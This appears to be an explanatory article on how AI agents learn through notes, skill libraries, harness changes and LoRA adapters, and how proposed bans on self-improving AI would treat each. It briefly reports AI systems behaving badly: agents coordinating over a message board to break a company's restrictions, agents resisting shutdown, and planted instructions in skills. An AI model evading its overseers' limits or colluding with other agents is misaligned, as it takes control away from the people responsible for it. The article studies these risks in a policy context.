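# Agent memory, skill libraries and accumulated context under bans on self-modifying AI

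## How an agent can learn without retraining

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps. It calls software tools, looks at the results and decides what to do next. An agent can improve with experience in two ways. Developers can train the language model further, which changes the numbers inside it. Or the model can stay unchanged while the agent saves notes, records of earlier cases and reusable code, which it reads again when a similar task comes up. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, observe that developers increasingly build agents by reorganising what surrounds the model rather than by changing the model itself.

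Several proposals for regulating AI would forbid systems from improving or modifying themselves. Whether such a ban covers agents that keep notes depends on what changes when an agent learns from its own work.

### The parts of an agent

The model is the part of an agent that training produces. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context to an output. Its response to a given context depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Leading models have upwards of a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use.

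The context is everything the model receives for one response: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of tool calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they keep no information from one call to the next. A chatbot that appears to remember the start of a conversation has received that text again. A context can hold only a limited amount of text, and models use long contexts unevenly. Zhou and colleagues note that models are much worse at finding information in the middle of a long input.

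The model runs inside a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and defines the harness as all the code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model. The harness assembles the context and controls which tools the model may call and when a run stops. Tools are functions, such as a web search, a database query or a payment, that the harness runs when the model requests them. To issue a refund, for example, the model produces text that names the refund function and the amount. The harness parses that text, calls the payment system and puts the reply into the next context.

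The remaining part is the memory store, a set of files or a database outside the model. The agent writes to it and later reads from it, and its contents remain after a session ends.

### How a note changes the next decision

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent that can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. Refunds above $500 need a second approval code, but nobody has told the agent this. In March a customer asks for $620 back for a faulty bicycle. The agent calls the refund function, and the payment system rejects the call with an error message about the missing code. After some searching, the agent finds the function for requesting a code, gets one and completes the refund.

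At the end of the case, the harness prompts the model to write down anything worth keeping. The model writes, "Refunds above $500 need a second approval code, so request it first." The harness saves this entry in the memory store with its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings are close together. The harness can therefore find relevant entries by embedding a new request and retrieving the entries nearest to it.

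Two weeks later another customer requests an $800 refund for a sofa. The harness embeds this request, finds the March entry among the nearest neighbours and copies it into the context. The agent now asks for the approval code before it calls the refund function, and the payment goes through on the first attempt.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write this cycle as a set of functions:

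- Formation: M′ = F(M, φ)
- Evolution: M_new = E(M′)
- Retrieval: m = R(M, o, Q)
- Action: a = π(o, m, Q)

M is the content of the memory store, and φ is the raw material of a case, such as tool outputs and error messages. F extracts candidate entries from that material. E fits them into the store and may merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and discard entries of little use. R picks the entries m that bear on the current observation o and the task Q. The policy π then chooses the action a. If the model is frozen and the harness is unchanged, π is the same function in both refund cases, and the action differs because m differs.

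Real systems have worked this way for years. Reflexion, an early example, prompts a model to reflect on its failed attempts and adds its remarks to later contexts. Sumers and colleagues quote one such remark from a household task: "there is no dishwasher in kitchen".

Looking things up is not yet learning, however. A support agent that searches a fixed company manual also retrieves text by similarity, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "memory" for systems that must also decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. A support agent with this kind of memory would add to its store as it handled refunds, while the manual would stay the same.

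The cycle can also fail at retrieval. When the search misses the right entry, Zhou and colleagues write, the system behaves "as though it never remembered" it. Irrelevant entries also do damage because they distract the model. For example, the March note will probably also surface for an $80 refund, and the model then has to recognize that it does not apply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that the problem tends to grow with the store, because every low-quality entry makes the useful ones harder to find. As a result, an agent that records everything can perform worse than one that records less.

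### Working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory

The usual terms for what an agent stores come from CoALA, a scheme by Sumers and colleagues. They took the terms from Soar, an architecture for AI agents that predates LLMs and borrowed from the psychology of human memory.

Working memory holds what the agent needs for the decision it is making, such as the customer's message, the order record and the current goal. Episodic memory holds particular past events, such as a $620 refund that failed in March because a code was missing. Semantic memory holds knowledge that applies beyond any single event, such as the $500 rule. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things. In a language agent, some of it is implicit in the model's weights and some is explicit in the agent's code.

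In this scheme an agent learns whenever something writes to its long-term memory, so saving a note and fine-tuning the model are both learning. Sumers and colleagues count both the agent's code and the model's weights as procedural memory. They call writing to it "significantly riskier" than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or decision-making, though agents that edit their own code have appeared since.

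*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) accepts CoALA's distinction between semantic and episodic memory but objects that CoALA does not give them different rules. It argues that a fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it develops into a pattern. If the shop raises its limit to $1,000, the agent must replace the semantic note at once or it will keep requesting unnecessary codes. The record of the March failure remains true but becomes less useful. Han and colleagues also warn against taking the psychological terms literally, because a retrieved episode is an engineered record and nothing like a human recollection.

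Entries can also move between categories. Several episodes may condense into one general fact. When a procedure keeps recurring in the records, the harness can promote it to a skill, which is a stored procedure that the agent reuses. A skill may be executable code, written instructions or a folder with both. Zhou and colleagues no longer count a procedure as memory once it becomes a skill.

### What fine-tuning and adapters do instead

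Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. To teach the refund rule this way, developers would collect examples of large refund requests where the correct response is to ask for a code. They would run the model on these examples, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Reinforcement learning uses scores on the model's own attempts instead of correct answers. After either kind of training, the agent doesn't need a note about the rule, because the tendency to ask for a code now comes from the weights.

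A rule stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, and the model doesn't have to search for it and risk missing it. But the rule is harder to control. Zhou and colleagues note that developers cannot correct even a single fact in the weights, such as the name of a country's head of state, without risking side effects on other abilities. Huang and colleagues rate the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model had learned before, as high for memory in weights and negligible for external stores. The weights also don't contain the refund rule in readable form, so anyone checking whether a model has learned it has to test the model.

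An adapter is a cheaper variant. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, which transform one list of numbers x into another list y. Full fine-tuning may change any entry of such a matrix. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, the layer then computes

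y = Wx + BAx

If W has k rows and d columns, then B has k rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is much smaller than k or d. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

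The savings on a whole model can be even larger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports training 10,000 times fewer numbers and using a third of the graphics memory. Little quality seems to be lost. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing work by Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning with roughly 67 per cent of the compute when configured correctly. Thinking Machines Lab's intuition is that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a megabit or gigabit of training data contains.

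An adapter complicates a rule about self-modification because it can be kept separate from the model or merged into it. If BA is stored in its own file, the original weights are unchanged and an engineer can detach the adapter later. The engineer can also add BA to the original matrix W and store the sum in its place. Both arrangements compute the same function, apart from rounding, but an inspector who compares the model's weight file before and after would find a difference only in the merged version.

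### The refund rule in four forms

The agent's discovery about refunds can therefore take any of four forms. It can remain a note in the memory store. It can become a script that checks the amount, requests a code if the amount exceeds $500 and then issues the refund. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built a library of programs this way. The discovery can also become a change to the harness, so that the software intercepts every refund call above $500 and fetches the code before the call goes out, even if the model didn't request one. Or it can become an adapter trained on examples of correct refunds.

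| Form | What changed | What the new behaviour relies on | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | A line of text in the memory store | The search finds the note and the model follows it | Delete the line |
| Script | A file in the skill library | The model chooses to call the script | Delete the file |
| Harness change | The program around the model | The code runs on every refund call | Restore the earlier version |
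| Adapter | Extra weights beside or inside the model | A trained tendency, present in every response | Detach the adapter, or restore the old weights after a merge |

A supervisor who reads the refund log may see the same sequence in all four cases, an $800 request followed by a code and a payment. The forms behave differently in unusual cases. If a customer talks the model out of the procedure, for instance, the changed harness would still enforce it, but the model might disregard the note. The forms also differ in who can make the change. The agent can write a note or a script as it works, but it can edit its harness only with permission. An adapter requires a training run, which an engineer or an automated pipeline has to start. The form can also change later, because developers can train a model to behave without a note as it did with the note in its context, a technique known as distillation.

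Researchers disagree about what counts as part of the agent, and they classify the four forms differently as a result. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, use "agent" to mean the model and class external memory and skill libraries as its tools. By that definition, an agent that writes a note improves its tools without changing itself, and only the adapter clearly changes the agent. They place memory that modifies weights on the boundary between tool and agent. Sumers and colleagues would group the script, the harness change and the adapter as procedural memory, but not the note. Zhou and colleagues count memory and skills as parts of the harness, so if an agent is a model plus a harness, all four forms change the agent.

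The four also differ in how easy they are to inspect. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, external stores offer the strongest support for tracing where an entry came from and proving its deletion, and memory inside the model offers the weakest. For stored workflows, skills and code, they list a separate requirement, control over "experience reuse and self-modification". That would class the script as self-modification, even though it is an ordinary text file that anyone can open and read, and its wording may differ from the note's by little more than syntax. It is unclear which of the four a rule against an AI modifying itself would forbid.

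## What the proposed bans on self-improving AI say

Since 2024, campaign groups, researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed restrictions on AI systems that improve themselves or one another, but none has become law. The proposals range from single sentences in public declarations to draft treaties with numerical limits.

The proposed bans define what they restrict in different ways. A definition can be based on mechanism (how a system changes, for example through training that adjusts its weights), capability (what the system can do, however it gained that ability), or autonomy (how much of the improvement happens without human involvement). An agent that saves a note about refunds can meet one kind of definition but not another.

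### Limits on training

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out, and sets these limits:

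- Above 10^24 FLOP, no one may train a model. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, no one may give further training to an existing model.
- Between 10^22 FLOP and those ceilings, developers need approval from inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which include its weights. Saving the refund note, writing a script and editing the harness are not training runs.

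An adapter does need a training run, but a small one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose the shop's developers train a model with a trillion weights on 1,000 example refunds of 1,000 tokens each, going through the examples three times. Training on those 3 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/550 of the level at which monitoring starts. The definitions don't specify whether a model that developers retrain every night undergoes one long run or many short ones. If the nightly runs counted as one, this model would reach the monitoring level after about a year and a half. The adapter's numbers would still be parameters if they were kept in a separate file, so storing them there would make no difference.

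All four forms of the refund rule are therefore lawful under an agreement meant to stop superintelligence. The agreement's definition of AI includes systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance", but its numerical limits apply only to learning that changes parameters.

The agreement also restricts research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares these definitions and sets out the research limits in Article VIII. The article covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable ones) that would increase capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Better memory software would make AI more efficient to use, so this wording seems to cover it. But the definition of those methods excludes "methods that do not change the parameters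 of a trained model, such as prompting". Retrieved notes reach the model in its context, as a prompt does, so research on memory is probably exempt. However, the definitions don't name memory stores or skills, and the treaty's research division could later change which research is restricted.

This exemption fits how inspectors would enforce the rules. They would check whether chips are training models or only running existing ones (inference). An agent that writes and reads notes is doing inference, so an inspector watching the chips would see little difference between it and an agent that had learned nothing.

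Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan focuses on training and that controls on inference would be more invasive. They think governments would need such controls once a trained model could cause a catastrophe when used, or could automate much of AI development. They also consider any innovation that makes much better use of inference a major risk to the agreement, because it might arrive with little warning. Memory and skill libraries could be such an innovation, and the definitions as drafted would not restrict research on them.

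### The dispute over "found systems"

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The other three rule out AIs that can break out of their environment, unbounded AIs, and superhuman performance at general tasks, according to the blogger starship006 (2024), who objects that the conditions are costly and would probably be unpopular.

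If the condition applied to every program that might count as AI, it would cover a great deal of ordinary software. The plan therefore limits it to "found systems", meaning AI systems found through mathematical optimization, as opposed to AI systems and other code that people write. Neural networks are the obvious example, because training sets their weights instead of a person choosing each one.

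Participants in an online discussion of the plan disagreed about the limit. One reader wanted to drop the condition altogether, arguing that it would add little protection against most dangers and would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the found-systems limit makes the policy much less burdensome, because it applies to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most innocuous software alone. Someone pointed out in response that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems run on weights found by methods such as gradient descent, so the definition would include them all and the policy would still be onerous.

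The two sides are partly counting different things. Systems found by optimization are a small share of all software, but they include almost everything that people now call AI. The limit therefore fails as a way to exempt some language-model agents but not others. A defender of the ban could still answer that the condition leaves people free to use ChatGPT and forbids only using it to improve AI. How much use that would rule out depends on what counts as an improvement. If a saved note counts, the ban would cover a lot of everyday use.

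ControlAI restated the condition in March 2025 in a submission to the US government, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). In this version AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and the condition applies "particularly" to systems "not directly written by humans". That qualification could describe either the system being improved or the system making the improvement. The first is the more natural reading. Under it, an AI that trained the refund adapter would be altering a found system, but an AI that wrote a note would not, because the model would stay the same. Under the second reading, the note, the script and the harness change all count, because a found system wrote them.

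The contrast between found and human-written systems doesn't cover a refund script written by the agent, since no human wrote it and no optimizer found it. The script would fit the 2025 phrase "not directly written by humans", if a script counts as an AI system at all. An agent that generated fifty versions of the script and kept the one with the best test score would be doing a simple form of optimization, as some agents that rewrite their own harness do.

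The word "other" also matters, because an agent that reads only its own notes isn't improving another system. However, the submission separately lists "autonomous self-improvement" among the capabilities a regulator should prohibit, and ControlAI wants these prohibitions to apply even to models too small to need a training licence. The submission also proposes requiring licences for applications, partly to keep modified models compliant when their capabilities increase. It doesn't mention memory, and adding a note to a store probably doesn't modify a model in this sense.

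### Bans on autonomous self-improvement

Two declarations from 2026 use autonomy as part of their test. The shorter wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dated January in New Orleans. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", it opposes designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It defines none of these terms and doesn't mention agent memory. Its most relevant provision is a privacy principle that would let people delete their data from active systems, along with inferences drawn from it. That principle would cover some of an agent's notes about customers.

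Read literally, the clause on architectures forbids the refund agent. The agent's developers designed it to record lessons from its own cases and act on them later, without an employee approving the entries, and it gets better at its job as a result. The clause forbids the ability to self-improve as well as the act, so it would prohibit the agent even before the agent had saved any notes.

There are good reasons to doubt that the signatories meant this. They agree only with the spirit of the principles, and the other items on the list are much more alarming than a note about approval codes. Courts often interpret a vague term in a list by the terms around it, and read that way, self-improvement would mean something that threatens human control. A defender of the agent could also argue that "self" refers to the model, which hasn't changed. Researchers disagree about whether memory is part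 of the agent, and the declaration doesn't settle this.

Among the four forms, the word "autonomously" has the odd effect of allowing the adapter but not the note. An engineer who retrains the model on a year of refund cases has improved it, but the system has not improved itself, whereas an agent that writes one line of text without asking anyone has. A rule based on mechanism would cover the adapter first and might never reach the note. An automated pipeline that retrained the model every night would also fail the autonomy test. The note would probably be allowed if a supervisor had to approve each entry before the agent could keep it, though the declaration doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough.

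The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, is worded more narrowly. In it, Nobel laureates and other participants at a Vatican meeting in July 2026 oppose "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" that goes ahead "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". Their principle therefore applies only when no human takes part, the improvement is recursive, and nobody is able to monitor and stop it.

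Improvement is recursive when each gain helps produce the next. The refund note doesn't meet this definition because it makes the agent better at refunds but no better at learning. A change to the harness could meet it. Suppose the agent rewrote its instructions for choosing which lessons to save, and so began to save better lessons, including lessons about how to write instructions. Each round of changes could then improve the next while the weights stayed fixed. The laureates would still accept this if people could monitor and halt the agent, but it could violate the Pro-Human clause, which has no exception for supervised systems.

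Neither declaration is legislation, but their wording matters because vague terms can move from declarations into rules. ControlAI's submission proposes a regulator with the power to prohibit autonomous self-improvement, and it defines the phrase no more closely than the declarations do.

### Bans on capabilities

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text and that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

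The definition comes from a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar. It covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that violated the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The announcement includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, while the summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of that capability.

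Under a capability test, it doesn't matter where a lesson is stored. If an agent handles refunds equally well with a note, a script, a changed harness or an adapter, all four have the same status, and a rule about approval codes brings none of them near the threshold. But stored experience could matter a great deal for a system that was already close to it. If the "system" is the whole agent, its memory contributes to its capabilities. If the "system" is only the model, attaching a memory store or a folder of skills is a modification, and one of the easiest to make. The summary doesn't mention memory, but the definition seems to cover it on either reading.

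Read literally, this wording could make a developer's model prohibited after release, even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose a company releases a model that falls short of the threshold, and a year later someone else publishes a folder of skills that pushes it past the threshold. Anyone can download the folder and copy it next to the model, so the model can now easily be modified to exhibit the banned capabilities. The full bill may deal with such cases, for instance by defining "easily" or by fixing the date at which the test applies. The summary does task the new agency with monitoring frontier systems at every stage of their lifecycle, which would include the period after release, when agents accumulate most of their experience.

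The sponsors' main example also involves stored text. The announcement describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages, some about a shared message board, and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. It doesn't mention any retraining during the incident. A rule that applied only to changes in weights would not have covered agents that influence one another by posting and reading text.

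### A bill that measures instead of banning

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) contains no ban. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in August 2026. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker page, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists it as H.R. 10180, at the "Introduced" stage. The sponsors are concerned that the largest laboratories increasingly use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

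The bill works through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that signs memorandums of understanding with AI developers so it can test their models before release. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do the tracking. Under the bill, NIST could sign such a memorandum with the developer of a frontier system only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much AI had contributed to researching or developing that system. The disclosure could include an estimate of how much of this work was done without human review, and the method used to make the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the new system can do AI research autonomously.

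The phrase "self-improving" appears only in the bill's title. The operative provisions refer to AI that helps research or develop AI, and they don't contain the words "memory", "notes" or "skills". A shop whose support agent learns about refunds would have nothing to report, but a laboratory might have to report a coding agent's contribution to a new model, whether the agent relied on a skill library or on its weights alone.

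The tests could miss abilities that an agent gains from memory, because they take place before release, when its memory store may be empty. An agent that can't complete a research project on its first day might be able to after six months of saving notes and scripts. Testers could load the store with experience first, but the bill doesn't require it. The same problem would arise under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act if the regulator judged a system's capabilities only before release.

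### The refund rule under each text

The table applies each text to the case from the previous section, in which the agent itself writes the note, script or harness change and an engineer trains the adapter. ControlAI's row covers only its condition on AIs improving other AIs.

| Text | Main test | Note | Script | Harness change | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Mechanism | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed at this size |
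| ControlAI | Mechanism, by how a system originated | Depends on which system must be "found" | Same as note | Same as note | Allowed, unless an AI runs the training |
| Future of Life Institute | Autonomy | Forbidden if read literally | Forbidden if read literally | Forbidden if read literally | Allowed |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Autonomy and recursion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless it is recursive and nobody can monitor and halt it | Allowed |
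| Sanders and Casar | Capability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* | None, since it only measures | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The refund rule is an easy case because it contains nothing about AI. Suppose an agent at an AI company helps engineers train new models. After one project it writes, "Sorting the training data by difficulty cut the compute we needed by a fifth." This note is still one line in a text file, and saving it doesn't change any weights.

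Under the treaty draft, the work behind the note could now be restricted research, because it improves a method for creating frontier models. If the treaty's research division classed it as banned, sharing the finding would be illegal too. ControlAI's condition applies much more directly, because one AI is helping to improve another. If the company had signed a memorandum, it might have to tell NIST about the agent's contribution. If one of the new models later replaced the model inside the agent, the improvement would start to become recursive in the laureates' sense.

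In each of these cases, the lesson matters because it is about building AI, and moving it from the note into a script or an adapter would not make it harmless. The Pro-Human clause is the exception because, read literally, it treats an agent that learns how to train better models the same as one that learns when to ask for an approval code.

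## Voyager's library of code, and agents that keep written notes

None of these proposals distinguishes a saved note from a saved script, although the two change an agent in different ways. Storing scripts goes back to Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built on GPT-4. They could exchange text with GPT-4 but could not retrain it, so any lasting improvement had to come from outside its weights.

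Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players explore a generated landscape, gather materials and make better tools, first from wood, then stone, iron and diamond. Each level depends on the one before, so the game tests whether an agent can build on what it has learned.

### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager repeats four steps:

1. The harness gives GPT-4 a description of the agent's inventory and surroundings, with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 proposes a new task that should be within reach. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
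2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The harness runs the program in the game and returns any error messages, along with reports such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". GPT-4 then revises the program.
3. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the program achieved the task and, if it didn't, suggests a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds the agent moves on to another task.
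4. If the program worked, the harness saves it in the library with an embedding of a short description of what it does.

For each new task, the harness retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best and copies them into GPT-4's context. New programs can call old ones, so a program that makes a pickaxe could call an earlier one that gathers wood. To encourage this, the prompt includes an instruction to write general functions that GPT-4 can reuse in more complex ones.

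The check in step 3 is an admission gate, a test that a proposed note, skill or code change must pass before the agent may keep it. Voyager's gate is a language model, and it makes mistakes. For example, it sometimes failed to count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

### What the library contributed

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents that Wang and colleagues adapted to the game. It was also the only agent to make diamond tools, though in only one of three runs. The library can't be credited with the whole lead, because AutoGPT, the strongest of the other agents, also lacked Voyager's curriculum and its check on finished programs.

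A better measure of the library's contribution is how Voyager performs without it. Without the library, the agent made wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but it took 29 rounds on average to make iron tools, compared with 21 with the library, and it never made diamond tools. Its discoveries also levelled off late in the run. We would expect this pattern if the library matters, because the library starts nearly empty and is useful only once it has filled up.

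The rest of the system mattered too. The number of items the agent found fell by 93 per cent when random tasks replaced the curriculum and by 73 per cent without the check on finished programs. A skill library also can't make up for a model that writes poor skills; the agent found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four tasks it had not attempted, such as making a compass. They gave each agent three attempts per task and a limit of 50 rounds. They also gave AutoGPT access to Voyager's library.

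| Agent | Successful attempts, out of 12 | Average rounds to succeed, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 | 26 to 36 |
| AutoGPT | 0 | None succeeded |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 | 30 to 39 |

The library mostly saved Voyager time. AutoGPT's result is more relevant to a ban on self-improvement, even though twelve attempts are too few to measure the size of the effect. Without learning anything from its own experience, AutoGPT succeeded at tasks it had previously failed, because Voyager had written some files and a person had copied them across. Under ControlAI's condition, this counts as one AI improving another, but a rule about training would not cover it because both agents ran on GPT-4, whose weights never changed.

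### How a note differs from a program

The refund agent could store its lesson about approval codes as a note or as a script. The note has an effect only if the model reads it, recognizes that it applies and carries out the steps. With the script, the model only has to decide to call it, and the script then checks an $800 refund the same way every time.

Scripts are also easier to test than notes. An engineer can run the refund script on $499, $500 and $501 in a test copy of the payment system and see exactly what it does. To test a note, the engineer must have a model handle one batch of refunds with the note and another without it, then compare the results. The comparison is statistical, and it holds only for that model, because a newer one might interpret the note differently.

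Programs can also call one another without anyone rereading them. A script for handling returned goods could call the refund script, and a script for closing an account could call both. Any correction or mistake in the refund script then affects the other two. Notes can refer to other notes, but the model has to find each one and work out how they fit together.

Notes have an advantage over code in cases their author didn't foresee. If a customer asks for a refund in euros, a model that has read the note can check whether the $500 limit applies after conversion, while the script would compare the unconverted number with 500.

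In practice the difference is smaller, because scripts usually pass through the model too. GPT-4 receives Voyager's programs as text in its context and may call them, copy parts of them or ignore them. If the search misses the right program, that program has no effect, just like a note that isn't retrieved.

### Skill folders

Many current agents store notes and code together. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Skills format, in which each skill is a folder. The folder must contain a text file called SKILL.md, which has a name and a short description followed by instructions. Scripts and other files are optional. The format comes from Anthropic, which released it as an open standard in December 2025. In October 2026 the company handed it over to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex load skills in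 this format.

A harness loads a skill in stages to save space in the context. The model first sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If a skill looks relevant, the model reads its instructions, and it opens or runs the skill's other files when the instructions call for them.

A refund skill might have the description "Use when a customer asks for money back." Its instructions could be to check the order, run the script for the approval code and pass suspicious requests to a supervisor. The script would handle the approval code because it must be exact, leaving the model to judge which requests are suspicious. Other skills contain no code. Chalef and colleagues reproduce one that lists eight written steps for cooling an item and putting it in the right place in a simulated house.

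The format covers how to package and load a skill but not how an agent should learn or check one. According to Chalef and colleagues, people write the skills in most deployments. A ban based on autonomy would be harder to enforce because a SKILL.md file written by an engineer may look exactly like one written by an agent. An inspector would need a record of where each skill came from. Chalef and colleagues sell a service, Zep Agent Skills, that keeps such a record and links each part of a skill to the events that support it.

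### Testing a skill before the agent keeps it

Admission gates differ mainly in whether they run the new skill. The gate in *Memento-Skills*, a system by Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), runs it. When an attempt fails, a language model picks the skill most likely to have caused the failure and rewrites its files. The system then generates a test case, runs the revised skill on it and has a model score the result. If the revised skill fails the test, the system restores the earlier version.

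Zep's gate checks the evidence for a new skill rather than running it, because running it would require a safe test environment and login details for every customer's software. A tool, a person or an outside system must have confirmed that the attempt behind the skill succeeded, so the agent's own report is not enough. One language model proposes the skill, and another compares each claim in it with the recorded events. Scanners look for personal data and instructions that an attacker may have planted. Customers can require a person to approve every skill, but approval is automatic by default.

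Chalef and colleagues also adjust a skill's place in the search results after admission. Its search weight is

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k sets how much the original evidence counts. If k is 4, a refund skill based on a single case starts with a weight of 0.5. Three confirmed failures in a row would lower it to about 0.29, making the agent more likely to see other skills first.

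Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured what a gate achieves. Their agent repairs faulty programs over 12 rounds. The faults come in nine families, such as errors at the boundaries of a range or errors in ordering. In each round the agent attempts some repairs, and a frozen model acting as editor uses the visible results to propose a new version of the agent's skill, a written instruction of 360 characters. The update rule is

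K(t+1) = K′(t) if the gate accepts K′(t), and K(t) otherwise

K(t) is the current skill in round t, and K′(t) is the proposed one. The gate runs the agent with each version on the same test tasks. It accepts the new version only if the results show with enough confidence that the agent improves on hidden tests for the current family. The results must also rule out, with similar confidence, a loss of more than 0.02 on any other check, including checks for families from earlier rounds.

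Whether a gate helps overall depends on more than how many bad proposals it stops. Suppose a proportion p of proposals are useful and improve the score by G on average, while the rest lower it by L. If the gate accepts a share a of the useful proposals and a share b of the harmful ones, the agent improves on average only when

p · a · G > (1 − p) · b · L

For example, suppose 30 per cent of proposals are useful and raise the score by 5 points each, while the rest are harmful and lower it by 5 points each. An agent that accepts every proposal loses an average of 2 points per proposal. If a gate accepts 80 per cent of the useful proposals and 20 per cent of the harmful ones, the agent gains an average of half a point per proposal.

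In the experiment, the strict gate did not stop learning from lowering the agent's average score. Cheng and colleagues scored the agent from 0 to 1 on separate tasks from all nine families. An agent that never learned averaged 0.775. The agent with the gate averaged 0.713, barely better than the 0.703 of an agent that accepted every proposal. In each of the eight runs the gate accepted one instruction, about boundary errors, and in six of them the overall score then fell. The instruction raised scores on boundary tasks by 0.398 but lowered scores on another family by 0.461. The gate couldn't have detected this drop, because it accepted the instruction in the first round, before any other family had appeared.

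Cheng and colleagues fixed this by supplying the instruction only for boundary tasks, which raised the average to 0.816 without changing the instructions or the acceptance decisions. In a larger experiment with 27 runs in varied order, the agent kept a separate skill for each family and averaged 0.848, compared with 0.793 without learning. None of the 63 skills it accepted lowered the next score. A looser gate averaged 0.036 higher, although 11 of the 287 changes it accepted did harm. The strict gate avoided those losses but also rejected many useful changes.

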